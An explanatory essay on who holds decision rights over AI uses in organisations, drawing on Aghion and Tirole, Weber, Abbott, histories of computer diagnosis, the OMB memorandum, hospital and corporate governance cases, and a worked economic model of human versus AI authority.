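# Who decides what counts as a good use of AI in an organisation

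## What is being decided, and by whom

An organisation that adopts artificial intelligence (AI) has to settle which uses of it are acceptable, who may approve them, and who has the final say when a system's output conflicts with a person's view. Many groups claim a part in these decisions: executives, the technical staff who build or install the systems, the professionals whose work the systems affect, other workers, the people the systems are used on, and outside bodies such as regulators and insurers. Laws and internal rules assign some of these decisions to particular people. Whoever knows most or acts first tends to make the rest. Medicine is the best-documented case, because doctors are a long-established, licensed profession and have been arguing about computers in diagnosis since the late 1950s.

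### Six decisions in one question

A hypothetical hospital is considering a tool that analyses CT scans of the chest (X-ray images in thin slices) and flags those that may show a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. Such a clot can kill quickly, and scans often wait in a queue before a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, reads them. The management committee lists whether to use the tool as a single agenda item, but it involves at least six decisions.

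| Decision | What the hospital has to settle | Kind of question | Who usually claims it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy it | Whether the money would do more good elsewhere, for instance on another radiologist | Mostly value | Executives |
| What counts as accurate | Whose readings serve as the correct answers, and how many false alarms are tolerable | Technical performance, with value inside it | The supplier's engineers, the hospital's data staff, radiologists |
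| When it runs | On every chest scan or only where a doctor suspects a clot; all day or only at night | Fit with the work | The radiology department and IT staff |
| Whose reading prevails | What happens when the tool flags a scan that the radiologist considers clear | Fit and value | Radiologists |
| Who may stop it | Who can switch it off after a run of errors, and on what evidence | Technical performance and value | Executives and IT staff |
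| Who answers for harm | Who compensates the patient after a missed clot | Value | Lawyers, insurers and courts |

Technical performance is how often the tool is right, and on which patients and scanners, which a test can measure. Fit concerns the work around the tool, such as whether a flag raised at three in the morning reaches anyone who can act on it. The people who do that work are usually the ones who know. Value concerns what the hospital should want. No test can settle that, and patients, who have the most at stake, seldom take part in the hospital's discussions about it.

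Technical decisions can contain value judgments that few people notice. The clot tool estimates the probability that each scan shows a clot and raises an alert when that probability is above a decision threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 scans show a clot. With a low threshold, the tool catches 95 of them and raises 150 false alarms, while with a higher one it catches 85 and raises 30. An engineer can measure these results, but an engineer's training gives no special help in judging whether finding ten more clots is worth 120 more false alarms, each of which takes a radiologist's time and may frighten a patient or lead to needless treatment.

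### Holding the right and having the control

When the hospital's chief executive signs the contract with the supplier, they exercise formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision. Formal authority over one specified choice, such as approving a tool or overruling its output, is a decision right, and a hospital can assign dozens of these separately. If the chief executive knows little about lung scans and signs whatever the head of radiology recommends, the head of radiology has real authority, which is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the formal right.

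The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) drew this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They pointed out that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp projects their subordinates propose. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she holds back when the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because she might well choose something worse.

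Real authority can pass from a person to a tool in much the same way. The radiologist who signs the report on a scan has the decision right. But if forty more scans are waiting and she accepts every flag after a glance, the tool's output and whoever chose its flagging threshold effectively settle the matter.

The hospital will delegate some decisions on purpose. Delegation means handing a decision, or part of one, to another person or to a system. For example, the hospital delegates when it lets the tool move flagged scans to the front of the queue without anyone approving each move. It will probably want to leave judgement to people, where judgement means deciding what to do in a particular case that data and rules do not settle. A patient with a faint shadow on the scan and a recent brain haemorrhage calls for judgement, because the usual drugs for a clot make bleeding more likely.

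If the hospital goes further and lets a committee of radiologists and data scientists set the threshold, with no patient or nurse on the committee, it has set up a small technocracy, meaning rule by people chosen for technical knowledge rather than by those affected or their representatives. People have long disagreed about whether this is a sensible arrangement.

Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority draws on the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber observed early in the twentieth century that the officials of a modern administration can control it even though they do not own its money, buildings or equipment and have to account for their use of them. A cabinet minister is nominally in charge of a department, but over the years the trained official who stays on is more likely to prevail. Weber described bureaucracy as "control on the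 basis of knowledge", by which he meant both technical training and the knowledge officials gain through service, as they learn the facts of their field and accumulate files that outsiders do not see.

Weber counted hospitals among his bureaucracies, and the clot tool shows why. The staff who run the imaging software do not own it, but they know which alerts reach a doctor's phone and which go to a log that nobody opens. An executive who wants to overrule them must first ask them how the software works. Weber described this as a general tendency and did not count cases. The tool also does not quite fit his account, because much of the technical knowledge belongs to the supplier's engineers, who are not hospital officials.

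### How an occupation comes to own a task

Radiologists have a source of control besides their posts. By law or custom, only certain people may issue the report on a chest scan, and that would still be true if the hospital replaced all its managers. In 1988 the sociologist Andrew Abbott called an occupation's accepted claim to control a kind of work its jurisdiction. He argued that occupations compete for jurisdiction over problems, so one occupation's gain is often another's loss. An occupation wins jurisdiction when the law, the public and colleagues in the workplace accept that its knowledge equips it to deal with a problem, and loses it when a rival makes a more convincing claim or the problem itself changes.

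New technology unsettles these arrangements by creating tasks that nobody yet owns. *The AI of the beholder* (Scarbrough, Chen and Patriotta, 2024) follows Abbott in describing how professions try to take over such tasks and so extend their reach. CT scanners once had this effect. Stephen Barley's 1986 study of their arrival, which the paper discusses, recorded conflicts over jurisdiction and found that radiologists at different sites understood the same machine differently.

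Earlier machines mostly caused disputes between neighbouring professions over work at the edges of their fields. Scarbrough and colleagues suggest that AI affects the core of a profession's work, because it casts doubt on the value of the expertise that separates one profession from another. It also lets in challengers from outside the professions, and software companies are obvious candidates.

How serious the threat is depends partly on what expertise is. Scarbrough and colleagues describe two views, both taken from other scholars. On the first, expertise is a store of knowledge and skill that a person or machine possesses. A tool that finds clots as reliably as a radiologist then has the relevant part of the radiologist's expertise, and the profession has reason to worry. On the second, expertise lies in dealings between people. It would include the radiologist's phone call to the ward,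 her sense of which questions the ward doctor forgot to ask, and the ward doctor's belief in what she says. A tool could match her on every scan and still take over only part of her expertise.

Members of the same profession can also disagree about AI. Scarbrough and colleagues studied people in different radiology roles within England's National Health Service. Frontline staff saw AI as encroaching on their jurisdiction and threatening their control over their tasks. People in other roles were more inclined to think it would complement or even enlarge their work. So when the hospital's committee asks the radiologists what they think of the clot tool, the answer will depend a good deal on which domain experts (people trained in the work the AI applies to) it invites.

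### Doctors and computers since the 1950s

Doctors were already trying to use computers for diagnosis in the late 1950s, as the historians of medicine Greene and Lea (2019) recount in *Digital Futures Past*. Physicians at Cornell Medical School and Mount Sinai Hospital worked with IBM engineers on a machine for diagnosing blood diseases. They modelled it on a slide rule by the British physician F. A. Nash, which had cardboard strips for symptoms that a doctor lined up to get a list of possible diagnoses. The team replaced the strips with punch cards and then moved to an IBM 704 computer. Another Cornell group, under the psychiatrist Keeve Brodman, tested a diagnostic system on nearly 6,000 outpatients. By 1959 Brodman believed that a machine could interpret symptoms correctly from start to finish.

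Computer diagnosis quickly drew objections that sound familiar today. Critics feared for the bond between doctor and patient. Many people disliked the idea of a diagnosis whose reasoning no human could follow, although Robert Taylor of IBM saw no more reason to copy the brain than to build a car with legs. In 1967 the magazine *Medical World News* said that diagnosis takes judgement, which a computer could get only from its programmers.

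The engineers also faced a deeper problem. To test a diagnostic system they needed ground truth, the answers treated as correct in training or testing, but medical experts often disagreed about the diagnosis, so it was unclear how anyone could know when the computer was right. The hospital with the clot tool has the same problem whenever two of its radiologists disagree about a small shadow. By 1969 the Cornell team had conceded that, even in a branch of medicine unusually easy to set out as a logical tree, the most it could promise was an algorithm that matched the existing textbooks. But Greene and Lea note that computer readings of electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, became so ordinary that people stopped thinking of them as computer diagnosis.

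In 1966, Stephen Yarnall and Richard Kronmal gave three reasons why doctors resisted computer programs for diagnosis, which Andrew Lea quotes in *Digitizing Diagnosis* (2023). Physicians had their own ways of reaching a diagnosis and did not welcome a system. Many of the programs made more work for them, with no immediate gain for doctor or patient. They also feared that a strange, impersonal machine might damage their relations with patients and even partly displace them. Ralph Engle, a member of the Cornell blood-disease team, came to worry more that some physicians were only too keen to let a laboratory test or a computer decide for them, and would find it hard to resist the machine's "aura of finality and correctness".

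In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its advice scored highest, at 1.42. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, so the doctors would accept a fallible adviser. The lowest score, −0.80, went to the idea that the system should become the standard for acceptable medical practice. On average, they did not expect such systems to threaten their self-image, but they leaned towards expecting more government control over their practices.

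The sample was well disposed towards computing, since 85 of the 146 doctors had signed up for a course on medical computing and only 41 per cent of the others approached returned the questionnaire. Doctors on the course had more optimistic expectations, but Teach and Shortliffe found no such differences between groups in what they thought a system should be able to do. The doctors' refusal to accept a computer as the standard is therefore harder to attribute to who answered.

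Ariane Hanemaayer reads the whole history as an implicit struggle for authority over the clinic. The survey lends that some support, as does *Why doctors don't use computers*, an older study in which practising physicians expressed more concern than students and residents (doctors still in training) about what computers might do to their professional role. The practising physicians had more to lose because their positions were already established. But a struggle for authority doesn't explain every refusal. A doctor who turns down a program because it adds to the day's work and helps nobody is making a sound point about fit, and the programs of the 1960s gave doctors plenty of reason to make it. Attitudes still vary. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists and AI experts described reactions to AI for chest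 X-rays that ranged from active resistance to pragmatic acceptance.

### Competence, authority and legitimacy

The doctors who accepted a fallible adviser but refused it as their standard were making a distinction that arguments about AI often miss. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) distinguishes a system's competence, which is how well it performs, from its authority, which is the decision rights and expectations of compliance that an organisation attaches to its outputs. Legitimacy is separate from both and depends on whether people regard that arrangement as appropriate.

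Their example is a system that recommends how to share out work. In one version, staff can question a recommendation and a manager decides whether to adopt it. In the other, the same software's recommendation becomes the default, and employees have to justify any departure from it. Similarly, the hospital could let radiologists ignore the clot tool's flags, or it could require a written reason for every override (a person's decision to act against a system's output). Requiring a reason gives the tool far more authority without making it any better at finding clots.

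A highly accurate tool has no authority if nobody has to look at its flags, while one that performs badly on this hospital's scanners can have a great deal if management has made it compulsory. Yasseri and colleagues point out that staff may have to follow a system they distrust, or may trust its advice but deny that it has any right to direct them. A supplier who responds to every objection with an accuracy figure is therefore addressing doubts about the tool's reliability but not objections to its authority.

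Legitimacy is the hardest of these to observe. Weber treated it as a belief among those who obey, and distinguished three grounds for it: the legality of rules and the offices they create, the sanctity of tradition, and devotion to an exceptional person. All three could be present in one hospital. The clot tool has legal legitimacy if the proper committee approved it. The radiologists have legal legitimacy from their licences and traditional legitimacy from long custom. A celebrated professor who supports the tool may persuade colleagues who have never seen the test results.

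Weber also warned that people obey for reasons other than belief, such as self-interest or the lack of any acceptable alternative. A radiologist who never overrides the tool may agree with it every time, or she may not have time to justify overriding it in writing. The override rate would be low in either case, so the hospital cannot take it as evidence that its staff accept the arrangement.

Even sincere acceptance is a limited justification, because people can accept an arrangement they do not fully understand. Yasseri and colleagues would also want to know who gave permission for the system, who benefits from its decisions, and who can contest them. Patients at the hospital might be content with the clot tool without knowing that anyone chose a threshold, let alone who.

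## How executives divide the right to approve AI uses

Companies seldom publish how they approve AI tools, but the procedure for US federal agencies is public. It comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees how agencies run. The memorandum's rules bind the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), so they would apply to the clot tool if the hospital in the example were a VA hospital.

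### From request to withdrawal

If the head of radiology asks for the tool, somebody must first decide whether this use is "high-impact", OMB's term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Most of the safeguards depend on the answer. OMB lists categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, and an official who thinks a listed use does not qualify must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can reopen the matter at any time. A use can be high-impact whether or not a doctor checks the output.

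If the clot tool is high-impact, staff have to test it before it goes live and write an assessment of its purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the tool then looks for gaps. The reviewer's comments go to whoever will accept the risk, and that person signs. OMB wants the signature at the lowest appropriate level, ideally from an official accountable for the results of the work. In a hospital that could well be the head of radiology, who asked for the tool, so much would depend on the reviewer's scrutiny.

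After the launch, the agency must monitor the tool for faults and changes in the software, the data or the way people use it. If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum requirements, the agency must stop it. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must recertify every waiver annually and report each one to OMB within 30 days. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum requirements if the officer certifies them, though staff should still apply the requirements where they can.

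*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a proposal for hospitals, is more specific about what an approval should cover. A named clinician would own each tool, and an oversight body would approve its intended use, the eligible patients, the forbidden uses and the route for reporting incidents. A new software version, a new device or a change in the mix of patients could reopen the approval. Under this proposal, the clot tool's supplier could not replace the software and rely on the earlier approval.

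Monitoring also takes staff. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) attributed the view in the title to an IT official at the US Agriculture Department. An approval that assumes someone will check the output does not change when the department loses the people who did the checking.

### One officer, a committee or the business units

An organisation can give the right to approve AI uses to one senior officer, to a committee drawn from several departments, or to the units that will use the AI, which must follow central rules. Many organisations combine these approaches.

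The US government requires every agency to have a chief AI officer. At least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024 under President Biden, and the Trump administration kept the post, according to Brookings. These officers set up the process, keep the inventory of AI uses and serve as vice-chair of a governance board under a deputy secretary. They have less authority than their title suggests, because the official closest to the work may be the one who accepts the risk. OMB expects them to oversee compliance and also to promote AI, and an official fact sheet that MeriTalk quotes called them "change agents and AI advocates". These duties conflict, because an officer whose success depends on adoption has a reason to be lenient about a doubtful use.

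The Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the department's revised AI policy, including its bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). One of those bans covers improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. The policy took effect in September 2026, the same month that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which belongs to the department, awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people. The agency said it would check any use of AI under the contract against the policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected that the officer could lift the ban without independent review, notice to Congress or an expiry date.

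Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply when the department wants to skip one of OMB's requirements. Those conditions give much less protection where a rule exists only in the department's policy. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, expected that any capable officer could put together a justification.

In companies, the usual worry is that a chief AI officer will have too little power. An opinion article in CDO Magazine argues that "a peer cannot strip authority from a peer", so a chief operating officer can ignore a chief AI officer's request to hand decisions to a system. It cites a survey in which fewer than one in ten chief executives and board members wanted a chief AI officer to lead AI strategy without the chief executive's active engagement. INSEAD Knowledge's *The CEO's AI To-Do List* also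 argues that the chief executive must take charge personally, because company-wide AI projects often go no further than the most senior person demands. These arguments rest on experience and little data, but they fit the federal cases. The title alone does not show whether a chief AI officer is a coordinator or can suspend the rules.

Hospitals tend to use committees to decide how AI is used. In *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, Idnay, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed leaders at 36 US medical research institutions about generative AI, which produces new text or images. Of these leaders, 21 also answered for an affiliated hospital. Committees drawn from several departments led the decisions at 80.6 per cent of the institutions, and clinical leaders did so at 50 per cent (respondents could name more than one group). Even so, 61.1 per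 cent described adoption as centralised and top-down. Senior leaders took part at 94.4 per cent of the institutions, and nurses, patients and community representatives did so far less often. Institutions with no formal committee did not involve patients or community representatives.

A committee can include several departments and still be made up of senior people. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a synthesis of published recommendations, calls for patients on the committee alongside clinicians, data scientists, lawyers and ethicists. In Idnay and colleagues' survey, only 13 of 36 institutions reported involving an ethicist. The survey has some bias because one leader answered for each institution and three-quarters of the institutions were still experimenting with the technology.

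A hospital can also combine the committee with a single officer. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, proposes a chief health AI officer who would vet new tools, watch how they perform and phase out the poor ones. The paper compares supervision on the wards to the work of hospital pharmacists, who monitor how doctors use drugs.

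One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecommunications company, leaves more to its business units. In early 2026 it had more than fifty AI agents in operation, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from a business research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the arrangement. The business unit defines what each agent is for, a central AI and data team designs and delivers it, and every agent goes through standard checks under a company-wide policy. No agent goes live without a named business owner who answers for its results. For an agent that reconciles accounts, the owner was the chief financial officer, while a finance leader placed inside the AI team managed it day to day. This keeps the decision close to people who know the work, but because they also want the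 savings, someone at the centre has to be able to refuse their proposals.

### Who owns which decision

In January 2026 the chief executive of a large American insurance company asked the senior team who owned AI. Six executives had an answer:

- The chief information officer said it was technology infrastructure.
- The chief operating officer said agents worked inside the company's workflows.
- The chief financial officer pointed out that AI was already making underwriting decisions that affected profit.
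- The chief risk officer saw a new kind of exposure.
- The head of personnel called agents a new category of worker.
- The chief data officer reminded everyone that none of it worked without her data governance.

The meeting settled nothing, and a few months later the company advertised for a chief AI officer.

The story comes from Stuart's *Who in the C-Suite Should Own AI?* (2026), as retold in Andrews's *Who Owns AI?*. Toby Stuart, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, sees the quarrel as a contest over jurisdiction in Abbott's sense. All six claims are true, because an agent that processes insurance claims is at once a workflow, a risk decision, a financial commitment, a source of labour and a user of data. Stuart therefore wants companies to settle who owns each decision about AI instead of asking who owns AI.

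In Andrews's account, the chief operating officer or the head of the business line would set an agent's goals and decide how to measure success. The chief information officer would decide how to build and secure it, and the chief data officer what data it may use. The chief risk officer and the company's top lawyer would set risk thresholds and the rules for escalating cases to a person. The head of HR would settle how people and agents share accountability, and the chief financial officer would decide whether the investment is worth making. A written map would record these rights in detail. For example, it would give the chief information officer the choice of model and the power to shut down agents that threatened the stability of the company's systems, rather than just ownership of "technology". A chief AI officer could keep the map up to date and convene the other executives when a new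 use didn't clearly fall under any one of them.

Dividing decisions this way is more workable than fighting over all of AI, and it matches how the clot tool breaks up into separate decisions. Executives can still disagree, though. If the insurer wants its agent to approve larger claims without a human check, the goal, the risk threshold and the investment case all change at once, and three executives can each use the map to claim the decision. Stuart expects the competition to persist because the technology keeps changing. The map also includes only executives, not claims handlers or policyholders. The insurer's meeting is only a single anecdote, and Andrews runs an executive-search firm that advises clients on hiring chief AI officers.

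A small poll by the consultancy Pearl Meyer suggests that the confusion is common. Gerut (2026), in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*, reported that only 34 per cent of top executives found it consistently clear who makes decisions about AI, against 53 per cent of board members and 57 per cent of managers below the top level. The poll covered 116 people, so each group was small. In another Pearl Meyer survey, covered by Fortune (2026) in April, 45 per cent of board members but only 22 per cent of top executives put clear ownership and decision rights among the top three factors in being ready for AI. Peter Thies of Pearl Meyer thought executives were less worried because many of them are involved with AI. Fortune noted that this shared responsibility looks to board members as if nobody is in charge.

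### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

While Stuart divides decisions among executives, the MIT CISR briefing, published in June 2026, mainly divides them between people and AI systems. It sorts decisions by ambiguity, meaning how unclear the answer is from the data, and by risk, meaning how bad and how hard to reverse the consequences of a mistake would be.

It also splits each decision into three activities. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. Acting covers gathering information, weighing options, recommending or authorising a step and carrying it out. Learning means tracking the outcomes, making sure someone is accountable for them and improving the process.

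| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Who frames | Who acts | Who learns | One NZ example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | People, in advance | AI | AI, while a human process owner watches for patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | Leaders, who set limits and tolerance for risk | AI within those limits, while people monitor it and handle exceptions | A human risk owner with authority to change the system | Upgrading a customer's plan |
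| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI together | AI, while people monitor it | The people or teams using the AI | Producing ideas for campaigns |
| Strategic | High | High | An executive sponsor | People, with support from AI | An executive sponsor | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

In the routine case at One NZ, an agent turns a marketer's request into a database query that selects customers for a campaign. The agent has cut the time this takes by 60 per cent. Marketing teams still review each list before a campaign starts, and may give the agent more freedom as their confidence grows.

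Customer service is a high-stakes use, with AI agents resolving more than 60 per cent of customers' questions in the company's app. Some can also change a customer's plan or open a support ticket. The rules for these actions are clear, but an error could be costly. Leaders decided that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and they used that constraint to decide which steps to automate and which needed a person. New agents start with small groups of customers.

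For campaign ideas, the agents generate options and the marketing team picks those that suit the brand, so people can catch a poor idea before it does damage. Managing the network's power use is strategic because it involves trade-offs between reliability, customer experience, cost and infrastructure priorities. Fifteen agents analyse network data, others combine the results, and one recommends how to manage the power, but people make the decision.

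Both of the last two cases are moving away from where the matrix puts them. The marketing teams are now developing campaigns that agents would run from start to finish, adapting to how customers behave. MIT CISR accepts that this moves them from exploratory to strategic and raises new questions about accountability. The company has also been adding closed-loop automation to its network agents, in which a system responds to its own readings without waiting for a person, even though the matrix assigns strategic decisions to people. Somebody has to notice when a use has changed type and have the right to stop it, but the matrix does not assign that job.

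The two classification schemes also cover different harms. MIT CISR defines high risk by financial, operational or reputational damage, while OMB defines high impact by effects on people's rights and safety. A tool that slightly delays care for patients who never complain might look low-risk to a hospital's finance department and still be high-impact under OMB's definition.

The matrix is based on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. The interviewees included heads of information, AI and data, and members of their teams, so the briefing describes how people in charge of AI think authority should work. Member companies fund the centre, and One NZ approved some of the material about itself. The briefing predicts that companies that follow the approach will move faster and reduce risk, but it does not compare them with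 companies that don't. The matrix offers reasonable questions to ask about a proposed use, but there is no evidence yet that the answers lead to better decisions.

### Where approval fails

The best-documented failure is at the VA. It lets staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, neither of which is specifically for clinical work. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that clinicians used them for clinical work anyway. According to TechTarget, staff shared 135 of their prompts with the inspectors, and 79 were clinical, including 56 for drafting notes and 17 for summarising a patient's care. Because staff chose which prompts to share, these figures can't show how common such use is.

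Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reported that the VA had not classed the tools as high-impact. In effect, staff who were allowed to use the software could also use it on patients' records, though no one had openly decided to allow this. An earlier article, Nextgov/FCW's *VHA lacks ‘formal mechanism’ for mitigating clinical AI chatbot risks, watchdog says* (2026), gives part of the reason. "An informal collaboration" between the chief AI officer and the leaders of the VA's AI institute was driving the use of AI in health care, and they had not properly coordinated with the department's patient-safety centre. The health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks. The inspectors thought this serious enough to issue a warning in January 2026, five months before their full report. Neither tool could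 search the web during the review, but Copilot Chat has since gained that ability, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VA OIG Report Highlights Governance Issues With AI Chat Tools*.

Officials can also openly exempt a use from scrutiny by how they label it. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the federal government's personnel agency advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. OMB's definition allows this reading because AI can contribute to a decision without being its principal basis, though rejected applicants might disagree with the label. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital whose ethics committee classed a new tool as a "practice study", which allowed it to go live without a formal clinical-trial protocol.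 Lawyers, security staff and clinicians helped design the controls, and the hospital's medical leaders authorised the tool collectively, but how much testing it had to undergo still depended on the committee's label.

Orders from the top put pressure on the whole approval process. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the software company Shopify, told staff in a memo he made public that using AI was now a basic expectation. Teams would have to show why AI could not do a job before they asked for more people, and performance reviews would cover AI use. An executive who gives such an order has already decided that using AI is worthwhile. Employees still have to work out which uses are sound, but anyone who doubts a particular tool now has to argue against an instruction.

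Staff can also bypass the approval process. Samsung barred generative AI tools from company devices in 2023 after finding that employees had put sensitive source code into ChatGPT. Such a ban reasserts the company's formal authority, but employees who find the tools useful may keep using them in secret.

Committees have more AI uses to judge than they can easily assess. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found from a national survey that 81 per cent of US hospitals used AI in 2025, and that those with at least one use reported about nine of the sixteen on a standard list. Use of generative AI rose from 32 to 77 per cent in a year, and 85 per cent of the hospitals using it had tools from outside developers, so their committees were often judging software the hospital had not written. In *Role-Differentiated AI Competencies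 and Curriculum Implications for Health Professions Education*, an expert imagined thirty clinical departments each insisting that its own tool mattered, and concluded that the hospital has to judge an algorithm much as a regulator judges a device.

Few hospitals have the staff that a regulator has. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that performed poorly at standard alert thresholds. The paper suggests that this and similar failures may reflect "compliance without understanding", where the paperwork is in order but the people responsible cannot judge the system. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reports from interviews that ethics committees and regulators lacked technical expertise. Some tools bypassed scrutiny while others were needlessly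 delayed, and one researcher felt that review boards were "trying to be too safe".

Even a competent committee may never see important doubts about an AI use. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, uses the term "qualification attrition" for the loss of assumptions, uncertainties and dissent as an analysis is passed along. Suppose an engineer notes that the clot tool caught 95 per cent of clots in testing but did worse on older scanners. An AI system summarises the note accurately, but a manager turns the summary into a slide that keeps only the 95 per cent, and the executive who signs runs a hospital with many old scanners. A longer report would not necessarily help, because readers could still miss the warning, and even a single page has room for it. Hill offers no data for this theory, but a hospital could check it by comparing the engineers'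 notes with the paper the executive signed.

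## When the human and when the AI should decide: an economic model

Approval procedures mostly set out who may sign off on a decision. Economists have asked who should have the right to make it, given that having this right changes how hard people work. Aghion and Tirole built a small mathematical model to answer this for a superior and a subordinate, and other economists later added an AI to the model.

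### Why real authority follows information

In the model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike at first. At least one would do serious damage, so anyone who can't tell them apart would rather do nothing than pick at random. Each person can investigate, which takes time and effort, and either learns what every project is worth or learns nothing.

If the superior learns about the projects, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate learns about them, real authority passes to him. He proposes his own favourite, and she approves it because it is still worth something to her and a blind choice could be a disaster.

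A hospital chief executive with thirty proposals to review examines each one less closely than she would if she had three, so she approves more of what her department heads want. Aghion and Tirole found that this overload has a benefit as well as a drawback. A department head who expects to get his way has more reason to study the options than one who expects her to overrule him. In their model, the organisation does better when superiors have somewhat more work than they can handle, because a busy boss can't easily go back on a promise not to interfere.

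Urgency has a similar effect. If the superior starts checking only when a proposal arrives, every week of checking delays the benefits. If the product will soon be obsolete, she checks only briefly, or not at all if the subordinate's aims are close enough to hers. A ward doctor whose patient is struggling to breathe is in much the same position when the clot tool's flag arrives before the radiologist's report.

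The superior can also give away the formal right to decide. The subordinate then works harder because nobody can overrule him, but she loses control even when she knows better. In the model, she therefore does better to keep the right when she already knows the field well. Contingent delegation is a halfway arrangement in which the subordinate acts without asking and the superior can stop him later at some loss. A hospital that lets the clot tool reorder the queue but can switch it off has a similar arrangement.

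*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends the argument to AI systems that propose the options and frame the trade-offs between them. These systems can gain real authority even though managers still sign off.

### Putting an AI into the model

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the superior's own investigation with an AI that investigates at no extra cost. The organisation then chooses whether the AI or a human employee has the final decision. One of their examples is a firm whose hiring manager doesn't want quite the same recruits as the firm does. The model needs six quantities:

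- E is the probability that the AI finds the organisation's best option.
- e is the human's effort, measured as the probability that the human finds out what the options are worth.
- B is what the organisation gains from its own best option.
- b is what the human gains from the human's favourite option.
- α is the share of B that the organisation still gets if the human's favourite goes ahead.
- β is the share of b that the human still gets if the organisation's favourite goes ahead.

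Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means no conflict. If the AI decides, the organisation gets on average:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

With probability E the AI finds the best option, worth B. Otherwise the organisation falls back on the human, who has found something with probability e and recommends an option worth αB. If the human decides, the order is reversed:

eαB + (1 − e)EB

The human picks their own favourite if they have found out what the options are worth, and otherwise follows the AI's recommendation, if there is one.

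If effort were fixed, the two payoffs would differ only when the human and the AI both know the answer. The AI's choice would then be worth B and the human's only αB, so the AI should always decide. In this model, the only reason to give the human authority is that people work harder when the decision is theirs.

The human works at least as hard with the decision right as without it, because an extra unit of effort gains them at least as much. When the AI decides, that unit gains the human (1 − E)b, since the human's findings matter only if the AI has found nothing. When the human decides, it gains (1 − βE)b, since a human who finds nothing still gets βb whenever the AI has an answer. The second amount is at least as large as the first because β is never more than 1. Under both arrangements, the human makes less effort as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues describe as the temptation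 to fall "asleep at the wheel".

### A worked example

Let B = b = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, and let effort cost the human e²/2. Each further unit of effort then costs e, so the human stops where e equals the gain from trying harder. That effort is 1 − E if the AI decides and 1 − 0.5E if the human does. The organisation's payoff is therefore E + 0.8(1 − E)² under AI authority and 0.8(1 − 0.5E) + 0.5E² under human authority. Without AI, effort is 1 and the organisation gets 0.80.

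| E | Effort if the AI decides | Payoff if the AI decides | Effort if the human decides | Payoff if the human decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.712 | 0.90 | 0.740 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.688 | 0.80 | 0.720 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.756 | 0.67 | 0.756 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.63 | 0.781 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.908 | 0.55 | 0.845 |

When E is 0.4, meaning the AI finds the best option two times in five, the human should decide, because that yields 0.72, compared with 0.688 if the AI decides. But both figures are below the 0.80 the organisation would get without AI, because the human's reduced effort loses more than the AI's help adds.

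The AI-authority payoff minus the human-authority payoff is 0.3E² − 0.2E, which is positive only when E is above two-thirds. The AI-authority payoff minus the no-AI payoff of 0.80 is 0.8E² − 0.6E, which is positive only when E is above 0.75. Human authority with an AI is better than no AI only when E is above 0.8, where AI authority is better still. An organisation with a free choice would therefore use no AI when E is below 0.75 and let the AI decide when E is higher. Keeping the human in charge of the AI is best only when E is below two-thirds and the organisation has to use the AI, perhaps because head office has already bought it.

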